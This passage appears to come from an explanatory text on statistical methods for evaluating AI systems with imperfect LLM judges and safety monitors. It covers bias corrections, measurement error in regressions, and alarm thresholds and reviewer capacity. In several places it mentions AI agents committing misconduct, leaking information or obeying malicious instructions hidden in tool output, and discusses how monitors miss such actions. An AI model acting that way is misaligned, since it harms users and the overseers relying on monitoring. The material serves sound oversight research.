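*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this ranking of the three corrections holds generally when the calibration sample is drawn at random from the cases under study. In large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, and PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance. Fitting the true rate, TPR and FPR together by maximum likelihood also achieves this minimum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad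 Judges* (2026) also uses maximum likelihood, and allows a judge's accuracy to vary between kinds of output.

The gap is largest for weak judges. In the paper's simulations with a J of 0.20, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The paper also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the methods used human labels for 10% of the votes. The judges' J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

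Although PPI++ did best, the judges added little. A tenth of the votes came to 41 to 49 labels per pair of models, and by the textbook formula, those labels alone would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide. PPI++ protected the evaluator from bad judges mainly by giving their verdicts little weight.

### How many gold labels an overseer can save

No unbiased method can get more out of a random sample of gold labels and a set of yes/no readings than PPI++ does, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024). With unlimited readings, one gold label does the work of

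1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between gold labels and readings:

ρ² = J² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / (reported rate × (1 − reported rate))

For the example overseer at a true rate of 5%, ρ² is 0.25, so 400 gold labels are worth about 535.

Dorner and colleagues then consider a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. The gold labels mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and the judge agrees with them no more often than the model answers correctly. If the judge is also right at least half the time, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of each gold label, no matter how many answers it reads.

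Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the judge makes 50 mistakes in grading them, as many as there are wrong answers. At best, the judge rejects all 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones, and each gold label is then worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. If the judge accepts every answer, it also makes 50 mistakes, but its verdicts don't reduce the number of gold labels needed.

A general proof works by finding how much variance is left once the reading is known. Let R be the probability that an answer is right, given the reading.

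- The variance left is the average of R × (1 − R).
- The judge is too weak for its verdicts to beat the simple guess that every answer is right, and that guess is wrong as often as the model is.
- Someone who guessed "right" with probability R would be wrong 2 × R × (1 − R) of the time. Random guessing can't beat the best guess, so the variance left is at least half the model's error rate.
- Without any reading, the variance is the model's accuracy times its error rate, which is less than the error rate.

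At least half of the original variance therefore remains, so the judge can at most halve the number of gold labels needed.

The savings in labels were smaller in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Dorner and colleagues found that yes/no verdicts cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes/no verdict helped a little, but it still saved less than half the labels when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

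The limit rises when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on a label's value rises from two to four. A monitor can make fewer mistakes than the model it checks, because noticing a harmful action may be easier than behaving well throughout a long task. If 2% of actions were oversteps, auto mode's monitor would misjudge only 0.7% of actions at its published error rates, and each gold label would be worth three. If fewer than about 0.5% were oversteps, the monitor's mistakes would outnumber the oversteps and the limit of two would apply again. The same arithmetic applies to crowdworkers whose verdicts are less reliable than the gold labels.

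### Reusing old gold labels

An evaluator can avoid this limit by reusing the TPR and FPR measured on earlier models. If those rates still apply, the Rogan-Gladen formula requires no new gold labels. PPI generally still requires them because the overseer's total error depends on the base rate.

Suppose the calibration sample has 200 harmful and 200 harmless actions. The example overseer flags 180 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones, so its reported rate is 50%, which matches the sample's true rate. PPI would therefore leave the reported 14% unchanged, while Rogan-Gladen would correct it to 5%. Weighting the labels can correct the PPI estimate, but only if the evaluator knows how likely each action was to enter the sample.

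Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where true accuracy was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration sample. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased across that range. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of human labels, but a change in the base rate is one exception.

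Rogan-Gladen still needs the TPR and FPR to stay the same. If they change because, say, the new answers are longer, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for short and long answers, correcting the rate for each group, and averaging the results. This works only for differences that the evaluator has thought of and has enough labels to measure.

Reuse is riskiest when the aim is to compare two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results from correcting one model's rate with another model's error rates:

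error = [true rate × difference in TPR + (1 − true rate) × difference in FPR] / J

Suppose both agents misbehave 5% of the time, but the example overseer's FPR is 0.10 on the old agent and 0.12 on the new one because the new agent's harmless actions look slightly more suspicious. Reusing the old rates would give an estimated misbehavior rate of 7.4% for the new agent, and more readings would not reveal the error.

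Fiedler found much larger errors on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. The judges read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Mistral Large was a poor judge of both models, with a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead based on Mistral's verdicts.

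| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate gold labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the estimate far worse than no correction, and the interval was too narrow to reflect the error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval did not include the true value of 4.8. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions into calibration and test sets, so part of that miss may be due to chance.

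Uncorrected verdicts can look better than they are because two errors cancel. On law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%, yet the difference between the models was almost exactly right. Dorner and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, in which a judge marks models against its own answers to yes/no questions. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, the better models get lower scores, because each extra question they get right is one where they disagree with the judge.

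Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a reason not to share error rates. But sharing them can be misleading even when the difference is small. On maths questions, neither judge's J differed clearly between the two models, which were practically tied, yet shared error rates still produced a confident lead for Qwen. J can also stay the same when the error rates change. If the example overseer's TPR and FPR both rose by 5 points on a new agent, J would still be 0.80, but the corrected rate would be about 6 points too high. Evaluators therefore need to compare TPR and FPR directly, which requires some gold labels for every model.

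## Studying relationships with overseer scores

An evaluator may want to know whether sessions with misconduct lead to more incidents, or whether a new round of training lowered misconduct. The overseer's score is the predictor (the variable that may explain another) in the first question and the outcome (the variable that another may explain) in the second. The same errors in the score usually do more harm when it is the predictor.

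### Noise in scores

Suppose a judge scores how severe the misconduct in each session was, and engineers record how many minutes they spent repairing the damage. The evaluator fits a straight line to the two. Its slope is the average number of extra minutes per mark:

slope = covariance of predictor and outcome / variance of predictor

Suppose each mark of true severity adds 10 minutes, and the scores contain classical error that is also unrelated to the repair time. Such error doesn't change the covariance with the repair time, which stays at 10 times the variance of true severity. But it adds to the variance of the scores, so

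apparent slope = true slope × variance of true quantity / variance of score = true slope × reliability ratio

With a reliability ratio of 0.8, the evaluator finds 8 minutes per mark instead of 10. If the sessions were more alike and the same judge's ratio fell to 0.5, the evaluator would find 5. Statisticians call this attenuation. Hausman (2001) calls it the "Iron Law of Econometrics" in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* and cites a review of research on schooling and pay in which the estimates were often 25% to 33% too low.

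Noise in the outcome does not bias the slope. If the evaluator compares the judge's scores before and after a round of training, the errors raise some scores and lower others in both groups, so the expected difference between the two averages stays the same. The interval around that difference widens by about 12% if the reliability ratio is 0.8 and training explains little of the variation between sessions. Running 25% more sessions would make up for that.

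Collecting more sessions doesn't remove the bias in the slope when the predictor is noisy. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, note that a study with very unreliable measurements may need 50 times as many cases to recover its lost precision, and that its estimate would still be biased. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, found the same problem when economists use AI readings as a predictor. The usual confidence intervals have about the right width but are centred on the wrong value, so a larger data set can make a wrong estimate look more certain.

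### Misread verdicts

Suppose 10% of sessions contained misconduct before the training and none do afterwards. If each period has the same number of sessions, the base rate over both is 5%. The example overseer flags 0.80 × 10% + 10% = 18% of sessions before and 10% after. The false positive rate appears in both figures and cancels:

apparent difference = J × true difference

The 10-point drop therefore looks like 8 points.

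The loss is larger when the overseer's verdict is the predictor. Suppose 5% of 100,000 sessions contain misconduct, and an incident follows 12% of those sessions and 2% of the others, again a 10-point difference. The overseer flags 14,000 sessions, but only 4,500 of them contain misconduct, so the incident rate among flagged sessions is 5.2%. The 86,000 unflagged sessions include 500 with misconduct and have an incident rate of 2.1%, so the evaluator sees a difference of about 3 points.

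Misconduct is present in 32% of the flagged sessions, which is the overseer's precision. It is also present in 0.6% of the unflagged ones, which is one minus the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged cases that are truly negative. The two groups therefore differ by only 31.6 percentage points in how much misconduct they contain, and the difference in incidents shrinks in proportion:

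apparent difference = (precision + NPV − 1) × true difference

In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) traces this result to the econometrician Dennis Aigner, who published it in 1973. The loss depends on the base rate because precision does. The table shows how large a true 10-point difference looks when the verdict is the predictor, both for the example overseer and for auto mode's monitor at its published TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.004.

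| Base rate | Example overseer | Auto mode's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 points | 8.5 points |
| 20% | 6.7 points | 9.4 points |
| 5% | 3.2 points | 9.1 points |
| 1% | 0.8 points | 6.8 points |

The two overseers have almost the same J and would do about equally well when misconduct is the outcome. But the one with few false alarms predicts rare incidents far better, even though it misses more misconduct.

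These formulas apply to plain differences between groups, but many researchers study yes/no outcomes with logistic or probit regression, which fits a curve instead of a line. In simulations that Hausman describes, misreading as few as 2% of the outcomes noticeably biased such a model. Researchers can avoid this bias by estimating the error rates together with the curve, if J is above 0 and they have chosen the right shape of curve.

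### When the errors favour one side

Random errors with the same rates in both groups can only shrink a difference between the groups, but differential errors, whose rates vary by group, can create one. Suppose a judge marks the answers of two models as correct or incorrect. On model A's answers, it has the example overseer's error rates. Model B writes in a confident style that makes the judge more likely to mark its answers correct, so on B's answers the judge's TPR is 0.95 and its FPR is 0.20.

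| Judge | True accuracy, A and B | Reported accuracy, A and B | True lead of A | Apparent lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates for both | 65%, 60% | 62%, 58% | +5 | +4 |
| Favours B's style | 60%, 60% | 58%, 65% | 0 | −7 |
| Favours B's style | 65%, 60% | 62%, 65% | +5 | −3 |
| Favours B's style | 60%, 65% | 58%, 69% | −5 | −11 |

The bias in model A's measured lead over model B equals the judge's average error on A minus its average error on B. In the third row, the judge scores A 3 points too low and B 5 points too high, which moves A's lead from +5 to −3. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework for using such models in research, gives the general rule. When the judge's score is the outcome in a regression, the estimated slope equals the true slope plus the slope from regressing the judge's errors on the predictors.

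Errors that average zero can still distort the relationship being studied. In an example from *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a language model stands in for people in a survey, and its answers are slightly too high for one political group and too low by the same amount for the other. If each error is half a mark, the errors cancel overall but the gap between the groups shifts by a whole mark.

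*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that each model also has its own pattern of errors, so a finding can depend on which model the researcher used. *Large Language Models* tested this on 2019 news headlines about 6,000 listed companies. Five OpenAI models, each with nine prompts, labelled the headlines as good, bad or neutral news, and a regression related the labels to later share returns. Changing the model or the prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. The paper also proves that no level of accuracy short of perfect guarantees a valid result in every regression.

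When the overseer's score is the predictor, the risk is that the cases it misses have different outcomes from those it catches. Suppose the example overseer misses the most skilful tenth of misconduct, and 30% of those sessions lead to an incident, compared with 10% of the sessions it catches. The average incident rate for misconduct is still 12%, but the apparent difference between flagged and unflagged sessions drops from 3.2 percentage points to 2.4.

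Farahat studied a seven-billion-parameter language model that labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts as remote or not. After correction, remote jobs paid about 15% more than comparable on-site ones, but the gap estimated from the model's labels was only 9%. The model raised few false alarms, so it would have passed a precision check, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. The missed adverts were longer and mentioned remote work only once, deep in the text. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

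Van Smeden and colleagues point out that turning a score into a flag can also make a harmless error differential. A session just below the threshold is more likely to be flagged by mistake than one far below it, and may also be more likely to cause an incident.

When one overseer measures both variables, its errors can make them look related when they aren't. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives the example of people who report both their exposure and their illness on the same questionnaire. Suppose a judge checks sessions for deception and harm, and neither ever occurs. If the judge wrongly flags the same confusing 10% of sessions for both, deception and harm will look perfectly correlated.

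### Berkson error and several predictors

Berkson error, in which the truth scatters around the score, has the opposite effects to classical error. Each extra mark on the score corresponds to one extra mark of true severity on average, so the slope against repair time is right. The scatter only makes the estimate less precise, as *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* explains for radiation doses.

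When scores are best guesses at the truth, using them as the outcome biases the slope towards zero, as Hyslop and Imbens (2001) show in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*. A best guess moves a doubtful score towards the overall average, so the groups' average scores also move closer together. With a reliability ratio of 0.8, a round of training that improves true quality by one mark would raise the best guesses by only 0.8 marks, unless the guesses already take account of which sessions came after the training. An evaluator who has both raw scores with classical error and best guesses should use the best guesses as predictors and the raw scores as outcomes.

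With several predictors, even classical error can bias a slope in either direction. Suppose misconduct depends only on a task's difficulty, and difficulty has a correlation of 0.5 with task length. The evaluator knows the length exactly but measures difficulty using a judge whose scores have a reliability ratio of 0.8. If every true quantity has a standard deviation of 1, the regression gives slopes of 0.75 for difficulty and 0.125 for length, when the true slopes are 1 and 0. Because the judge's scores capture only part of the difficulty, the slope for length includes some of difficulty's effect. If the true slope for length were −0.1, longer tasks would appear to increase misconduct even though they slightly reduced it.

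*Random measurement error* (Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues, 2018) used data from three studies of heart disease to show that random error in a risk factor, or in another variable that the analysis adjusted for, made some relationships look too weak and others too strong. Noise in a predictor also hides the shape of a relationship. If only severe misconduct causes incidents, noisy severity scores make the rise in incidents with severity look more gradual and closer to a straight line.

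### Corrections based on the size of the error

The simplest correction divides the apparent slope by the factor that shrank it. For the repair times, this gives 8 / 0.8 = 10 minutes per mark. For verdicts, the evaluator divides by J if misconduct is the outcome and by precision + NPV − 1 if misconduct is the predictor. Dividing by the same factor also widens the interval, so the correction doesn't make a weak relationship easier to detect. The correction requires nondifferential errors and a factor that fits the data. A reliability ratio or precision from another batch of sessions may not fit.

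Evaluators without gold labels can estimate the reliability ratio from two readings of each case. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the covariance between the readings equals the variance of the true quantity. But language models tend to repeat their errors. Suppose the true variance is 4 and the error variance is 1, but half of the error variance comes from errors that recur in the second reading. The estimated ratio is then 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the corrected slope is 8.9 instead of 10. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* says that repeated readings can't be used to estimate how much of the error recurs, and suggests trying a range of values for it.

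Regression calibration, which the same paper describes, also works with several predictors:

1. In a calibration sample, fit a regression that predicts the true state from the reading and all the other predictors.
2. Use it to replace every reading in the main data with a best guess at the truth.
3. Run the main regression on the best guesses.
4. Widen the interval to allow for the uncertainty in the first step, for example by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data.

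This turns the error into Berkson error, which does not bias a predictor's slope. In the incident example, each flag becomes 0.321 and each unflagged session becomes 0.006. The incident rate is 3.16 points higher for flagged sessions, and dividing that by the 0.316 gap between the two values gives an estimated rise of 10 points from no misconduct to misconduct. Regression calibration is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. It fails if the reading helps predict the outcome even when the true state is known, as in Farahat's job adverts. In simulations, Battaglia and colleagues also found that intervals from a closely related method missed the true value too often when the main data set was much larger than the calibration sample.

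In simulation-extrapolation, the evaluator adds artificial noise to the scores, measures how the slope falls, and extrapolates the trend back to zero error. In the repair example, the slope is 8.0 with the judge's own error, 6.7 when added noise doubles the error variance, and 5.7 when added noise triples it. Fitting a straight line to those three points gives an estimate of 9.1, while a quadratic curve gives 9.7, so the result depends on the choice of curve. The method also requires knowing the size of the judge's error. If it is unknown, the evaluator can repeat the analysis for several plausible sizes and report how the conclusion changes. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* develops this approach for both methods.

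### A second overseer as an instrument

An instrumental variable is a second variable that is related to the truth but not to the errors in the first reading. A second overseer's score can serve as one:

slope = covariance of second score and outcome / covariance of second score and first score

If the two overseers err independently, the numerator is the true slope times the variance of the truth, and the denominator is the variance of the truth. Their ratio is the true slope, so the calculation doesn't require the size of either overseer's errors. Errors that the overseers share make the denominator too large and the estimated slope too small, as with repeated readings. The method is also unreliable if the second score barely tracks the truth. Hausman warns that with such "weak instruments" the standard errors can be too inaccurate to reveal the remaining bias.

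Using a second overseer as an instrument overestimates the slope when verdicts are yes/no, even if the overseers' errors are independent. The first overseer's misses and false alarms shrink the denominator by a factor of its J, so the estimate is the true slope divided by J. In the incident example, a plain comparison gives 3.2 points, the instrument gives 12.5, and the true difference is 10. Multiplying the estimate by J would correct it, but the evaluator has to know J. Hyslop and Imbens show that an instrument can also introduce bias where there was none, if the first score is already a best guess.

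With three or more overseers, it can be possible to estimate their error rates from the pattern of agreement between them. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) uses this to correct regressions without gold labels. Its central assumption is that the overseers err independently once the true state and certain measured features of the text, such as its difficulty, are known. The overseers can therefore share errors that come from those features, but any other shared error breaks the assumption.

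### Bounds when the size of the error is unknown

If the scores have classical error, two regressions can bracket the true slope. The ordinary regression, which predicts repair time from the score, gives a slope that is too small. Predicting the score from the repair time and inverting the slope gives a value that is too large, because this treats all the scatter as error in the score. The lower bound divided by the upper bound is R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. If the ordinary slope is 8 minutes and R² is 0.3, the true slope lies between 8 and about 27. When R² is only 0.01, as is common with rare incidents, the upper bound is 100 times the lower one. Hausman adds that there are no such bounds if the errors are related to the part of the outcome that the score doesn't explain.

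In 1995, the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived bounds for data in which some unknown part is wrong. If at most 10% of an overseer's verdicts are wrong, in any pattern, the true rate can be up to 10 points above or below the reported one. The overseer in the training example flagged 18% of sessions before training and 10% after. With that error limit, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28% before and from 0% to 20% after, so misconduct may have risen by as much as 12 points or fallen by as much as 28. The 8-point drop would prove that the training helped only if fewer than 4% of the verdicts in each period were wrong.

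Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, extend this kind of analysis to groups of language models and to regressions. They do not assume that the models' errors are independent, because models share training data and methods. They consider every assignment of true states that fits the readings and the known limits on the error rates, and find the smallest and largest regression slopes these assignments produce.

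The incident example shows how wide such bounds can be. Suppose the evaluator knows that the TPR is exactly 0.90, the FPR 0.10 and the base rate 5%, but not which verdicts are wrong. At one extreme, all incidents in flagged sessions occurred in sessions with real misconduct, and every session with misconduct that the overseer missed also had an incident. Misconduct would then raise the incident rate by 23 percentage points. At the other extreme, no session with misconduct had an incident, and misconduct would lower the rate by 2.6 percentage points. Without an assumption about how the errors relate to incidents, the evaluator cannot tell whether misconduct raises or lowers the incident rate, even when the error rates are known exactly.

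### Gold labels linked to outcomes

Gold labels can replace that assumption if they come from the cases under study, so that the evaluator has the true state, the overseer's reading and the other variables for each labelled case. *Large Language Models* recommends running the regression on the overseer's readings, running it again on the overseer's errors in a random gold-labelled sample, and subtracting the second slope from the first. This is the regression version of prediction-powered inference.

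In the third row of the table on the two models, A is 3 points behind B in the readings. Apart from chance, the gold labels would show that the judge's errors lower A's score by 8 points relative to B's, so the corrected difference would be −3 − (−8) = +5 points. With 400 gold labels per model and unlimited readings, the 95% interval would be ±4.5 points, compared with ±6.7 for the gold labels alone. The correction also limits the harm from trying many prompts until one gives the desired result, because after correction all the prompts give estimates of the same quantity.

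Gold labels and outcomes are not always available for the same cases. Battaglia and colleagues offer a correction that requires only the overseer's false positive rate from a separate sample. They applied it to the link between pay and remote work in a large set of online job adverts that a highly accurate classifier had labelled. Most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected intervals. Farahat objects that the correction assumes that errors are unrelated to pay and that false positives are about as common as misses. When he compared his own model's labels with the employers' labels, he found roughly 300 apparent false positives and 2,600 misses.

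When readers can determine the truth from the records, Farahat recommends having them audit both flagged and unflagged cases without seeing the outcome. In his data, a person's labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when they could see the salary as when they could not, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that a session ended in an incident may be quicker to call the agent's behaviour misconduct, which would introduce differential error into the gold labels.

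## Deciding whether to act on an alarm

An engineer deciding whether to block an action because of an alarm needs to know how likely the alarm is to be right. The engineer also needs to know how much harm would come from blocking a harmless action (a false positive) and from allowing a harmful one (a false negative).

### How many alarms are real

Precision follows from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest in odds, the number of harmful actions for each harmless one:

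odds of harm after an alarm = odds before × TPR / FPR

An alarm from the example overseer therefore multiplies the odds of harm by 9. If half of all actions are harmful, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, and precision is 0.90. If one action in a thousand is harmful, they go from 1:999 to 1:111. Over a million actions, the verdicts look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
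| Harmless | 99,900 | 899,100 | 999,000 |

Only 900 of the 100,800 alarms are real, so precision is 0.9%. People who overlook how rare the harmful actions are will expect a much higher precision, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Catching every harmful action would raise precision only to 1.0%, while cutting the FPR from 10% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same point about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At that FPR, a detector that catches only 70% of the intruders' records still has a precision of 58%. Axelsson expected security staff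 to learn to ignore a detector whose alarms are usually false, even if they had time to check every one.

Precision also improves if the overseer checks only the riskier actions, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends for fraud checks. Suppose a simple rule picks out 50,000 of the million actions, including 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The example overseer would catch 810 harmful actions, compared with the 900 it would catch by checking everything. But it would raise only 4,910 false alarms, and precision would be 14%.

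Current models can fall short even when positives are much more common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested language models at predicting unethical behaviour and calculated their precision at a base rate of 8%. None reached a precision of 70% while missing at most 25% of the positives. The example overseer would fail too, with a precision of 44%.

### What the mistakes cost

Alarms can be worth acting on even if most are false, provided that a miss costs far more than a false alarm. The expected loss per action is

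base rate × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

A perfect overseer has an expected loss of zero. Never blocking anything means missing every harmful action, and always blocking means raising a false alarm on every harmless one. An overseer is worth consulting only if its expected loss is lower than that of both policies.

Compared with never blocking, the example overseer prevents 900 harmful actions at the price of 99,900 false alarms. Blocking on its alarms therefore pays only if a miss costs more than 99,900 / 900 = 111 times as much as a false alarm. Compared with always blocking, it spares 899,100 harmless actions and lets 100 harmful ones through. If a miss costs more than 899,100 / 100 = 8,991 times as much as a false alarm, blocking everything is cheaper. In general, the overseer is worth consulting when

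(1 − base rate) × FPR / (base rate × TPR) < cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm < (1 − base rate) × (1 − FPR) / (base rate × (1 − TPR))

The table gives the loss over the million actions, in thousands of false alarms. The last column uses the published error rates of auto mode's monitor, a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.004.

| A miss costs as much as | Never block | Always block | Example overseer | Auto mode's error rates |
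|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 50 | 999 | 105 | 12 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 1,000 | 999 | 200 | 174 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 10,000 | 999 | 1,100 | 1,704 |

Meteorologists use the same calculation to decide when a storm or frost warning justifies precautions. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measures a forecast by the share of avoidable loss it removes, compared with the better of always acting and never acting. That share is at most J, and it equals J when always acting and never acting lead to the same loss. In the example of a million actions, this happens when a miss does as much harm as 999 false alarms, and the overseer then removes 80% of the avoidable loss. It removes only 40% if a miss does as much harm as 200 or 5,000 false alarms.

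The break-even point rises as harm gets rarer. If one action in a million were harmful, blocking on the example overseer's alarms would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than 111,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) shows that as harm gets rarer, the expected loss also depends more on the FPR and less on the TPR.

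Someone who worries more about an unusually bad month than about a high average loss should accept more false alarms. In an example from Stephenson, a hazard strikes about once in 30 days and does ten times as much damage as the precautions cost. A false positive rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but a rate of 23% gives the lowest risk of a very large monthly loss. The extra precautions each cost a little and prevent some of the rare, large losses from missed hazards.

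The break-even point also depends on what happens after an alarm. If wrongly blocking an action wastes an hour of work, blocking every action the example overseer flags is worthwhile only when a miss would waste more than 111 hours. If a reviewer who is always right instead checks each alarm in one minute, the review is worthwhile when a miss would waste more than about two hours.

### Setting the threshold

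Many overseers give a score, and the user chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. If the score is a well-calibrated probability of harm, so that 2% of the actions scored at 2% really are harmful, the best rule is to block when

probability of harm > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold for blocking an action is about a 0.1% chance that it is harmful. At that threshold, blocking and allowing the action do the same expected harm.

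For other scores, the user can compare thresholds by their error rates. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra catch brings fewer extra false alarms than the cost ratio. For example, auto mode's cautious first stage has an FPR of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of oversteps, while the full system has an FPR of 0.4% and misses 17%. In the million actions, using only the first stage would catch 104 more harmful actions and raise about 81,000 more false alarms, or 778 for each extra catch. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than 778 times as bad as a false alarm. Judging the stage by its overall average of 91 false alarms per catch would wrongly favor it at cost ratios between 91 and 778.

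Companies that can't put a price on a miss often set a limit on false alarms instead. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the limit must apply to the right unit, whether that is a step or a whole task. If an agent takes ten steps to finish a harmless task, and each step has an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, about 40% of such tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will trigger at least one. The share would be lower if the false alarms clustered in the same tasks.

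An engineer also needs enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among the harmless calibration cases. The true FPR can then exceed 5% only if none of those cases came from the top 5% of harmless scores. With 59 independent cases, the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 is the minimum for 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 5%. For an FPR of 0.1%, the minimum is about 3,000. One of Gao's data sets had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for 95% confidence in even a 10% FPR.

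Even a threshold set on enough cases may not work on new ones. Gao tested probes that predict whether a small agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0%. Another probe ranked a random harmful attempt above a random harmless one 92% of the time, yet at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases with harmful attempts. Ranking accuracy averages over all thresholds, including many that give far too many false alarms to be usable.

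*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found a similar failure in a probe that looks for an agent about to leak information. A threshold set on the training episodes flagged 29% of the test episodes in which the agent refused to leak, instead of about 5%. With a threshold strict enough for halting the whole agent, the probe caught only 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

Some overseers have no suitable threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that if 2% of harmless actions get the highest possible score, any threshold that raises alarms has an FPR of at least 2%.

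### When reviewers run out of time

Checking the example overseer's 100,800 alarms at a minute each would take 1,680 hours, about a year's work for one person. If reviewers have time for only 5,000 and choose them at random, they will find about 45 of the 1,000 harmful actions. An overseer with auto mode's error rates would raise 4,826 alarms, so the reviewers could check them all and find 830 of the harmful actions.

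Because nearly all alarms about rare harms are false, review capacity in effect sets the FPR. If reviewers can check 5,000 alarms per million actions, the threshold must be high enough to keep the FPR below about 0.5%, even if the tradeoff between missed harms and false alarms would alone justify a lower threshold. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this effect by counting the delay each review causes to the work waiting behind it, so the busier the reviewers are, the riskier a case must be to justify a review.

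Reviewers can also work faster, but they then make more mistakes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called their capacity, and then gets steadily less reliable until they catch only 20% of dangerous actions. The overseer scored the risk of 125 deliberately difficult actions. With a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 72% let 22% through, even though the reviewer never saw the rest. With a capacity of 25, the best share to send was 64%. The best share is below 100% because of the assumed fatigue, which Turan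 did not measure in people.

A company can save reviewers' time by using two thresholds, automatically blocking cases with the highest scores, allowing those with the lowest and sending the rest to people. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and reviewers are always right, reviewers should get the cases whose probability of being harmful is closest to 50%. By the same reasoning, if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, reviewers should get the cases with a probability around 0.1%, where blocking and allowing are equally risky.

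*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer. When alarms exceed that limit, it recommends slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones, or adding reviewers. It also suggests testing reviewers under their normal workload with cases whose correct answer is known. A second overseer could recheck alarms before they reach a person.

### Wrong error rates and wrong costs

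The expected loss changes in proportion to the error rates. If the example overseer's TPR turned out to be 0.80 instead of 0.90, it would miss 100 more harmful actions per million actions. If its FPR were 0.20 instead of 0.10, it would raise 99,900 more false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, either change adds the equivalent of about 100,000 false alarms to the loss, increasing it by about half.

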